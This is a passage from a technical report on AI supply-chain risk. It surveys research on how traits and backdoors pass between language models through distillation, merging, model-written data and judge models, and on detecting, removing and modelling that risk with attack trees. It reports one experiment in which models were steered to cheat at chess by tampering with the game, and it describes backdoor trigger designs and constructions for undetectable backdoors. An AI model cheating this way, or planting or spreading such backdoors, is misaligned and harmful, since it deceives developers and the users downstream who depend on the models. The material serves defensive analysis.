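```

The shared starting weights are w, and d is the change that gave the teacher its trait. J describes how the outputs on the number lists respond to each weight, and s is the learning rate. The last line means that the step never points away from d. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's change, although it may move along parts of that change unrelated to owls. There is no similar reason to expect a student with different starting weights to move towards d.

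In most experiments, however, the teacher's weights don't change, because the trait comes from an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. A student trained on the teacher's lists learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the effect, and removing the student's version eliminated more than half.

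This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four animals, adding the vector directly to the model never produced the preference, and student models didn't learn those preferences from number lists either.

A single steering vector does not fully explain what a student model learns from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%. It failed completely on counts higher than those in the teacher's training, while the student got 11.1% of these right.

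### How much depends on a shared base

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student from another family, Nemotron, on a Qwen teacher's answers, and it counted letters no better than its control (9.5% against 9.3%).

A shared base is not strictly necessary, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of number-list experiments with small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

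| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller. But many firms will unintentionally pair a teacher and student that share a base, where the effect is strong, because so many models descend from a few bases. Qwen is one of these bases, and the effect is especially clear there.

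All these students trained on text. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token can train the student on those instead, which gives it far more information. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built on a different base model had more effect than one built on the student's own.

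Transfer through the teacher's probabilities is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the probabilities can favour the word "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and left out animal names, the transfer dropped sharply, and it almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Ordinary prose can also carry more meaning than numbers, and the covert preferences in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) passed between model families despite filters that removed obvious references.

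The effect also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it peaked at an intermediate adapter size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also varied with the system prompt. One student trained with a system prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would probably have missed the trait.

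"Artifact" is probably too strong, because Tang and colleagues got a preference to transfer while training all the weights of a small model. Still, a firm can't assume that an effect found with adapters will occur in its own training.

Once an attacker has corrupted the teacher model, subliminal learning can pass the trait to a student model without further action by the attacker. The trait is usually weaker in the student, and it is hard to predict whether it will transfer at all.

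### Backdoors in distilled models

Unlike a preference, which can affect a teacher's output on almost any subject, a backdoor is supposed to have no effect until its trigger appears. A developer who distils a backdoored teacher normally gives it ordinary prompts, so the student's training data may never include the bad behaviour. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly did not transfer to students. They then built triggers from several words that are common individually but rare together, and these backdoors transferred to students in four model families.

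For a trigger built along similar lines, the method of distillation made an enormous difference in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026). The teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests that contained the trigger. The table gives the average for four students:

| What the student trained on | Refusals when triggered |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.75% |
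| Teacher's number lists | 1.1% |
| Teacher's answers to ordinary instructions | 1.1% |
| Teacher's probabilities on number lists | 5.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions | 57.5% |

The 57.5% figure covers results ranging from 19.0% to 85.5%, and it comes from the most successful of four triggers. Even so, a developer who trains only on a teacher model's written answers seems fairly safe from an ordinary backdoor.

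Broader changes pass through text more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher model on practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. A student model trained only on this teacher's number lists scored 56.3%, compared with 47.4% when the teacher had not been trained on the questions. On GPQA, a harder test, the gap was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Text alone can pass a backdoor from one model to another if there is enough text. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, which they did 95.5% of the time. Students trained on 90,000 number lists with the teacher's probabilities answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time, but never did so when the name was a man's. The backdoor was much weaker in the students but had the same trigger. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million lists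 to pick up the backdoor, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

In one experiment, researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Student models trained on the numbers and probabilities it produced tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### When distillation changes the backdoor

A backdoor can also reach the student in a different form. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a rare two-letter string that made the teacher refuse. They distilled each teacher on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string, and also tested six other two-letter strings.

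| Model and position of the string | Right string, teacher → student | Wrong strings, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% → 16% | 51% → 19% |
| Gemma, random position | 99.9% → 79% | 14% → 26% |
| Qwen, at the end | 99.5% → 95% | 99% → 44% |
| Llama, at the end | 100% → 97% | 71% → 6% |

The first backdoor was lost. The second became weaker, and more wrong strings set it off. The last two became more precise, which made them harder for a defender to find by accident. The string's position in the distillation data also mattered. Gemma teachers refused wherever the string appeared, but when the distillation data had it only at the end, their students responded to it only there.

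Much of this behaviour came from the data. Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher and supplied the refusals themselves, and the Llama and Gemma students still learned the end-of-prompt backdoor from the 150 examples. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model, needed the teacher to learn it.

A backdoored teacher still helps an attacker who can slip prompts into the distillation set, because it generates the suspicious answers that the attacker would otherwise have to supply. This attack requires a second action, planting the prompts. De Muri and colleagues' approach avoids that step, but the attacker must guess which words the developer's data will contain.

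### Merging

Merging passes on the weights themselves, so a backdoor does not have to show up in any text. If a developer averages N models fine-tuned from the same base, the result is:

```
merged weights = base + (change 1 + change 2 + ... + change N) / N
```

Merging two models equally keeps half of the backdoored model's change, while merging seven keeps a seventh. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor designed to work after merging succeeded 91.67% of the time with two models, more than 87.5% with three, and never with seven. Its success rate therefore did not fall in proportion to the backdoored model's share of the merge.

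A developer can't rely on adding more models to weaken a backdoor. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), which treats a backdoor as a change one can add to or subtract from a model's weights, found that other models' changes may strengthen or weaken it. Combining several backdoors also produced a more effective one, which would help an attacker who supplied more than one of the models. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack that trained the backdoor on blends of clean and poisoned outputs to prepare it for dilution.

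The mixing proportions also matter, and developers often try several. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) therefore tests its defence along a path between the backdoored merged model and a cleaned one, since a good result at a single point might be misleading.

The attacker has nothing more to do after publishing the model, but the attack depends on someone choosing that model for a merge and giving it enough weight. The contamination can reach the merged model almost intact, grow stronger or vanish.

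### Text that returns to training data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Sometimes they generate this text on purpose. It can also enter the training data indirectly, when users publish a model's answers and a crawler copies them. The next model then trains on those answers and writes more text.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested the direct route. They poisoned models, asked them ordinary questions and found the poison in fewer than 0.1% of the answers. Most poison concerns a narrow subject or needs a trigger, and ordinary questions rarely mention the subject or contain the trigger. In the datasets they examined, at most 0.24% of the questions were relevant to the poison. Poisoning the first model more heavily made no difference, because the attacker still didn't control what people asked it.

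Liang and colleagues conclude that training on model-written text strongly resists ordinary poisoning. That may be too optimistic for large datasets. In one dataset of 939,343 questions, about 850 (0.09%) were relevant. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because the 850 questions don't necessarily produce poisoned answers and the behaviours differ, but a tiny percentage alone is little reassurance.

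The researchers also designed poison to appear in a model's answers to unrelated questions. The poison spread to the next model and worked about as well there as in the first. The attacker had to design it to spread from the start, but didn't need to act again.

We can only infer whether this happens on the open web. Liang and colleagues passed text directly from one model to another, without anyone publishing it, a crawler collecting it or a developer mixing it with human writing. Graf and colleagues tested a different part of the loop by planting comments that favoured one company. A model with 65 million parameters shifted towards that company by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of its training tokens, and by 18.6 points when they made up 0.1%. The researchers wrote the comments for the experiment, so the result shows that web text can change a model, but not that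 models fill the web with such text.

As a rough calculation, if 0.1% of a model's published answers carry the poison and 5% of published pages pass a developer's filters, five million published answers would put 250 poisoned documents into the next dataset. If half of all answers carried the poison, ten thousand would be enough. For the loop to continue, each generation of models must put at least as much effective poison into the next dataset as it received. Ordinary backdoors probably produce far less than this, because people seldom publish answers to prompts that contain a trigger. A bias that affects everyday answers is more likely to sustain the loop.

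### Models that grade or select data

Developers also use models as judges to score another model's answers or decide which ones to train on. A judge's choices can pass a trait to the student even though the student sees nothing the judge writes.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number lists for each prompt. A judge model, told to love a particular animal, picked the best and worst lists. Training the student to prefer the judge's choices shifted its preference towards that animal, and swapping the labels shifted it away. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. When the student trained only on the chosen lists, as in ordinary filtering, the shift was about a fifth as large for lions and a sixth as large for cats.

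The labels were somewhat artificial, because the researchers compared the probability the judge assigned to each list with and without its preference for the animal. This isolates the bias far better than an ordinary judge would. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) rewarded students according to the probability a judge assigned to their lists of numbers or invented words, without isolating the bias in this way. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals.

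The judge's preference transferred measurably to the student in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small: a fairly typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by 7%, and the animal that students named hardly ever changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model.

Other judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, students had shifted in six of twelve settings, but in two of those six the shift was away from the judge's preference. A corrupted judge can therefore influence a student without further action by the attacker, but the attacker can't be sure of the direction.

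Selecting training data can even create a trait that no model had beforehand. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of truly random numbers and calculated which numbers pushed a model towards a given favourite animal. By ignoring selected numbers during training, they changed which animal the model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so an attacker would need to know a great deal about the model being trained to misuse a filter this way.

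### Conditions and measured rates

As with the data-poisoning figures, these rates come from different experiments, so an analyst cannot multiply them together.

| Link | Condition | Measured result | What happens to the contamination | Must the attacker act again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on number lists | Same base model | Favourite politician: 0.06% in control, 78% in student | Usually weakened; sometimes absent or reversed | No |
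| Distillation on number lists | Unrelated Pythia models | 19% of students beat every control, by a median of 0.8 points | Very weak | No |
| Distillation on number lists | Same base, with teacher's probabilities | French backdoor: 95.5% in teachers, 23.5% in students | Weakened, with its condition intact | No |
| Distillation on ordinary prompts | Teacher's text only | Refusal backdoor: 99–100% in teachers, 1.1% in students | Almost entirely lost | Yes, or use a trigger designed to transfer |
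| Distillation on ordinary prompts | Teacher's probabilities; trigger made of common words | 57.5% on average in students | Weakened | No, if the attacker guessed the words correctly |
| Distillation with the trigger in 5% of prompts | Depends on model and position | 16–97% in students | Lost, broadened or made more precise | Yes, to plant the prompts |
| Merging | Equal weights | 91.67% with two models, 0% with seven | Nearly intact, then lost; other models can strengthen it | No |
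| Model-written training data | Ordinary poison | Under 0.1% of answers carry it | Mostly lost | Yes, or design the poison to spread |
| Model-written training data | Poison designed to spread | About as effective in the next model | Nearly intact | No |
| Open web, from one model to the next | Users publish answers and crawlers collect them | No measured rate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judge's scores | Same base model | Detected in 17 of 48 settings | Very weak; sometimes reversed | No |
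| Judge's scores | Different model family | Not detected in any setting | Apparently lost | No known method |

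## Upstream components that cannot be seen or checked

Suppose the publisher of the assistant's pretrained model distilled it from a teacher model. The publisher may have kept no record of which teacher. Or the record names a teacher that only its developer can inspect. Or the teacher's weights are public, but nobody can tell from them how the model will behave. Each case leaves a different hole in the firm's attack tree:

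| Kind of opacity | Example | What the tree lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded ancestor | A merged model whose maker listed no ingredients | The leaf itself |
| Closed ancestor | A teacher available only through an API | Evidence for the leaf's probability |
| Unreadable artefact | Weights that anyone can download | A check that would reliably catch a backdoor |

Better records help only with unrecorded ancestors. If a developer opens a closed model to inspection, the inspector still cannot interpret its weights.

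### How much lies upstream

Cesarano and Monperrus measured the software beneath a typical AI system. They chose 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering every job from collecting data to serving the finished model. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 packages. The whole stack has about 392 million lines of code, and 309 million of those come from packages that the system's operator never chose. The real total is higher, because the researchers did not trace the dependencies of C and C++ components.

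Those packages are the easier part of the problem because package managers record software dependencies automatically, so anyone can count them. No tool could produce a similar list of the datasets and models behind a set of weights.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe four gaps:

- Verifiability: an outsider cannot establish that a model is what its producer claims.
- Versioning: an operator cannot pin a whole working system and restore it later. A document search index, for example, works only with the model that built it, but nothing enforces the match.
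- Observability: when answers get worse, the operator cannot tell which component caused it. The index, a filter and the prompt may all have changed in the same fortnight.
- Traceability: nobody can list all of a model's ancestors or descendants.

Unrecorded ancestors are hard to trace, while the main problem with closed or unreadable ones is that they are hard to verify. Because of the gaps in versioning and observability, an analyst's rating of a closed model can also go out of date if the provider replaces the model.

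### Why a hash says nothing about training

An independent party can sometimes check ordinary software by recompiling the source code and comparing hashes, which differ if the published program contains something extra. Training rarely allows this check. The rounding differences described earlier usually produce different weights even in two runs without tampering, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. An attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster can publish a backdoored model with a correct hash and a valid signature.

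The training of OPEN-1B, described earlier, is reproducible, so Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that training is inherently non-reproducible is too strong. But even a perfect match between the retrained and released models would show only that the developer followed the stated procedure, not that the data was clean.

More practically, they propose using hashes for the steps that do give identical results every time, such as preparing data, converting file formats and quantising. A firm that downloads a volunteer's quantised model could quantise the original itself with the same settings and compare the files. A match would rule out tampering by the volunteer, so the firm would only have to trust the training.

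### Following LAION-5B forwards

No attacker put the child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B, but tracing it posed the same problem as tracing poisoned data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of which outside bodies confirmed. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it immediately and released a version with 2,236 links removed eight months later. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* explains that anyone with a derived dataset could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

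Nobody could do the same for models. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models. Even a well-known one, an older version of Stable Diffusion, remained easily available until Runway ML removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Less famous models are harder to find, since hundreds of academic projects used the dataset, by Knowing Machines' count in *Models All the Way*.

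A complete list of those models would still not show which ones were trained on the abusive material. LAION (2023) points out that the dataset contains links, not images. A developer who downloaded the images after the link to an abusive image had died, or who filtered out explicit pictures before training, did not train on that image. 404 Media therefore goes too far when it says that any model trained on the dataset was trained on abusive material. A developer would need a record of what it downloaded to settle the question for its own model.

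### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

Even with perfect records, a model's weights would still be unreadable, and for some models this problem has no solution. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

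One construction uses digital signatures, which a secret key produces and a public key checks. The company builds the public-key check into the classifier, which treats part of every application as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications fail the check and get normal answers. Someone with the secret key can adjust the last digits of an application to form a valid signature, and the hidden mechanism then determines the outcome.

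Without the key, no efficient method can find even one application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs at least this assumption. The construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who test the model's answers. Someone who inspects the weights might find the signature check. The guarantee therefore suits closed models best, because API customers can only test answers.

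The other construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input reverses the classifier's answer. An inspector could tell the tampered numbers from ordinary random ones only by solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction, for a different one-layer network, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. Each guarantee would fail if the problem it relies on turned out to be easy.

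The contractor follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the training steps would find nothing wrong. The customer has to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the contractor, because a contract that fixes only the data and settings still lets the contractor choose them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged. A firm that fine-tuned such a model would notice that the training had no effect, which limits the technique's use to an attacker.

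*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to the three researchers. People without the secret can produce manipulated inputs at least as good as those made with it. The paper's own construction avoids this weakness and covers deep networks. It is also harder to detect, because the backdoored and honest models have nearly the same statistical distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help. But the first layer must again be random and frozen, and the remaining layers must satisfy limits on how much they stretch or shrink differences. The backdoor is also narrower, because it only makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

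None of these constructions covers a language model trained in the usual way. Earlier work does cover some language models, but it uses heavy cryptographic machinery, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. The proofs also assume an attacker who can set weights or random numbers. Khilar notes that they have little bearing on a backdoor that a model has to learn from poisoned examples. In the assistant's tree, the proofs are a reason to distrust inspection on the contractor and pretrained-model routes, but a much weaker reason on the data route.

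### What detectors can find

In practice, detectors often find the backdoors that researchers plant. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced work towards a scanner for models with public weights. It looks for fragments of memorised training text that the model leaks, and for abnormal patterns in how the model distributes its attention across the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, where the output varies.

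This is a large improvement on an earlier public competition that Khilar describes, in which the methods recovered about 16% of triggers, comparable to choosing sentences at random. But the largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no alarms about one time in 18. The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a closed model. If it flags a model, the firm's main option is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

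Some newer methods search for clues to a backdoor's trigger rather than the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A human investigator could use that hint to look for the trigger, but an automatic test that only checks for bad behaviour would pass the model.

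Simpler methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights do badly on large models. Khilar cites one whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a multi-year research programme for the US intelligence agencies. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it takes much more computation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Microsoft's results, published twelve days after the report's date, suggest this view is too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed output.

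Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans. An honestly trained model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that works like a trigger for anyone who discovers it. A detector's alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Instead of asking for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and makes three requests:

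```
first:   x + u
second:  y − u
third:   (x + u) + (y − u)  =  x + y
```

All three answers are right at least 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, which soon becomes almost certain to be correct. A wrong answer planted for one particular pair, x and y, would have no effect, because the program never receives that pair.

The same approach provably neutralises backdoors, even undetectable ones, when the correct answers closely follow certain kinds of rule, such as a linear or polynomial formula. The proof needs no assumptions about the model itself, but it does not cover customers' questions, because their correct answers follow no such formula.

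The evidence on removing backdoors from language models is experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a training method that disturbs a model's internal activity and that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) have the same goal. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved because some of the backdoor may remain after treatment, so a firm still cannot set the probability of this leaf in its attack tree to zero.

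### Signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A firm that can't inspect a model may still be able to check records of its origin and contents. A signature shows who released a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for evidence of how the file was built. The in-toto framework produces a signed record for each step of a pipeline, and an AI bill of materials lists a system's components.

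| Tool | Steps it can block | Steps it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Altering a file on a mirror site; uploading new files under an abandoned name, if the firm checks who signed | A dishonest publisher, a stolen signing key, or poison from before the signing |
| SLSA | Uploading a release that bypassed the official build process | Corrupting the build process itself, or the data |
| in-toto | Swapping a file between two stages | A corrupted stage that signs its own output |
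| AI bill of materials | None directly, but it can reveal a shared base or a known bad ancestor | False or missing entries |

All four make it harder for outsiders to interfere with the chain, but none detects a participant who signs a false statement or who honestly signs a model trained on poisoned data. So attestations would help against an attack like LiteLLM's in March but not one like October's.

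SLSA and in-toto can both list several inputs to one step, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they argue that these formats cannot represent AI lineage because they assume each product has a single parent. The more serious obstacle is getting several organisations to fill in the records. Data licences may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and a company that admits to using a tainted dataset may be sued.

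The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers sign each saved state of a model and verify it before the next stage of training. It also recommends a manifest listing every data source with its version, origin, hash and preprocessing. Anyone with a model's manifest could have answered the question about LAION-5B for that model.

Evidence of adoption is thin and dated. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study that found records of origin on Hugging Face were often incomplete and rarely signed, but they give no newer figures. Developers don't seem to have found good substitutes. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 753 posts about security from Hugging Face and GitHub and found that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

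### What ignorance does to the calculation

Now add the unnamed teacher to the assistant's tree as another route for getting a backdoor into the model. Call the probability that this route works q. The three existing routes all fail with probability 0.684, and the trigger arrives with probability 0.5, so if the routes are independent:

```
root  =  0.5 × (1 − 0.684 × (1 − q))  =  0.158 + 0.342 × q
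```

If the firm knows nothing about the teacher, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the root anything from 0.158 to 0.5. An analyst who needs a single number might use q = 0.5, which gives 0.329. A manager who reads that figure can't distinguish it from one based on evidence, or tell that nearly all of the range comes from one missing record.

The guess also depends on how the analyst draws the tree. If the analyst splits the unknown teacher into two unknowns, such as its data and its training, and gives each a probability of 0.5, the root probability rises to 0.415. The risk appears to have grown by a quarter, although nobody has learned anything new. The range from 0.158 to 0.5 stays the same however many parts the analyst splits the teacher into.

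Keeping the range also helps the firm choose between defences:

| Defence | Root if q = 0 | Root if q = 0.5 | Root if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.329 | 0.5 |
| Block the data route completely | 0.073 | 0.286 | 0.5 |
| Halve the chance that the trigger arrives | 0.079 | 0.165 | 0.25 |

Blocking the data route is slightly better if the teacher is certainly clean, but it doesn't reduce the risk if the teacher is certainly corrupt. Halving the trigger's probability halves the risk in every column, and it is the better choice whenever q, the probability that the teacher is corrupt, is above about 0.025. The firm therefore doesn't need an exact value for q and only has to judge whether it is above about 1 in 40.

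Even with many unknown leaves, the analyst can find the range by running the calculation twice, once with every unknown at its lowest value and once with every unknown at its highest. This works because raising a leaf's probability never lowers the root's in a tree with only AND and OR nodes. Costs work in a similar way. If the teacher already has a backdoor that the attacker knows how to use, the attacker pays only the 5 for the trigger, so the cheapest attack costs between 5 and 40.

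A clean scan is useful only if the analyst has some other reason to trust the model, such as a publisher with a good record. Suppose a scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in testing, and never raises a false alarm. If the analyst assumes before the scan that q is at most 0.5, a clean result lowers that limit to 0.11, and the unknown teacher can then raise the root to at most about 0.195. But if the analyst accepts that q could be 1, it could still be 1 after a clean result, because a model that certainly has a backdoor can still pass.

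Missing records can also hide dependencies between leaves. If the firm doesn't know whether its assistant and monitor share a base model, it can't tell whether the probability of corrupting both is 0.021 or 0.102, even if the probability on each leaf is exact.

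## Whether a tree can represent contamination that spreads

A firm with complete records of where its models came from could draw them as a lineage graph. Cesarano and Monperrus define the nodes of this graph as artefacts, such as datasets and models, and the edges as the transformations that produce one artefact from another. They would also include decisions, such as the safety threshold a developer used to choose which version to release, because a different threshold could have led the developer to release a different model.

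The edges in a lineage graph need a direction. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, so a parent's weakness can pass to its child but not the other way round, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out. A lineage graph shows where contamination could travel but has no attacker, goal or gates, while an attack tree shows what an attacker has to do. There are six main reasons to doubt that a tree can do both jobs. Most have a good answer, though the answers have drawbacks.

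### Several parents and shared ancestors

In a strict tree, each component lies under only one other component, but a real model or dataset can derive from several. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, derives from both a Google image model and a Qwen language model, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026). In *Tracing the Roots* (2026), Li, Shang and colleagues used documentation to trace the sources of 83 popular datasets for fine-tuning and similar training. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links, whereas a tree with 430 nodes has 429 links. One dataset had taken in the same source by more than one route, and 46.48% of its examples were redundant.

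The obvious answer is to allow shared nodes, as the definition used by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues does. Refusing them can be very expensive. Suppose each generation has two models, A and B, and each derives from both models of the generation before. After 20 generations, the firm merges the last two:

```
Generation 1:     A1                     B1
Generation 2:     A2 (from A1 and B1)    B2 (from A1 and B1)
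...
Generation 20:    A20 (from A19, B19)    B20 (from A19, B19)
Firm's model:     F (from A20 and B20)
```

The lineage graph has 41 nodes. In a strict tree, F has two branches, and the number of branches doubles at every generation until there are 1,048,576 leaves, all copies of A1 or B1.

Few lineages are that deep today. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 109,211 models and found that most fine-tuning chains had no more than two generations, although the longest had 40. Five generations of the pattern above would give the strict tree only 32 leaves.

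This objection concerns the tree's size and the calculations on it. A tree can express any condition on a finite number of yes-or-no steps, provided that extra steps never undo a success. To build the tree, an analyst can list the minimal attacks, join the steps of each with AND, and join the attacks with OR. Many leaves may appear more than once.

The tree need not be as large as the million-leaf version either. If contamination always passed from parent to child, F would be contaminated whenever A1 or B1 was, and two leaves would be enough. If any link can fail, there are 1,048,576 minimal attacks, one for each route from the first generation to F. But every route from A1 to F passes through one of the two models halfway along, so the tree can split the route there. Splitting each half again in the same way gives an equivalent tree with fewer than 1,000 leaves. This tree still repeats the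 78 links many times, so the simple bottom-up rules would give the wrong probability. An analyst could calculate the correct probability from the lineage graph in 20 short steps, by working out for each generation the chances that neither model, only A, only B or both are contaminated.

### Loops through training data

Deployed models write text that later models train on, so contamination can spread in a cycle, and attack trees cannot contain cycles. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* links this restriction to the way analysts pass values up to the root. In a cycle, they have nowhere to start. Suppose a model is contaminated if its training data is, and the data is contaminated if the model is. These rules hold if both are clean and also if both are contaminated, so they don't determine which is the case.

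Dates remove the ambiguity. A 2028 model can train on text that a 2027 model wrote, but the reverse is impossible. Each generation can therefore have its own node:

```
The 2028 model is contaminated  (OR)
    Fresh poison reaches the 2028 model
    Contamination comes from the 2027 model  (AND)
        The 2027 model is contaminated  (OR, same pattern again)
        Its text carries the contamination into the 2028 model
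```

The analyst has to stop tracing contamination back after some number of generations, H. If each link passes contamination on with probability r, independently of the others, leaving out earlier generations changes the answer by at most r to the power H. With r = 0.5, the error after ten generations is at most 0.001. With r = 0.95, it can be as high as 0.6, and it takes 90 generations to bring it below 0.01. With r = 1, contamination always passes on, and no number of generations is enough.

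The number of generations can also grow quickly. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes an example system that retrains its model every hour. A tree covering 30 days would need 720 copies of the pattern.

Network security has a similar problem, because an attacker can often move from one machine to another and back. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) calculates probabilities on graphs with these cycles without deleting any connections, by stopping the calculation when it goes round a cycle. This makes sense for a network, where an attacker gains nothing by capturing the same machine twice. It is less suitable for training data, because a second pass through the loop can strengthen or weaken a trait, so separate nodes for each generation are safer.

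The larger problem is that nobody has a good value for r. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a single transfer, in which a poisoned image generator produced samples that gave a backdoor to a model trained on them. The evidence comes mostly from one family of generators. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), researchers would have to follow an attack into new training data, through another update and into the later behaviour of the same system to show repeated spread.

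### Contamination by degrees

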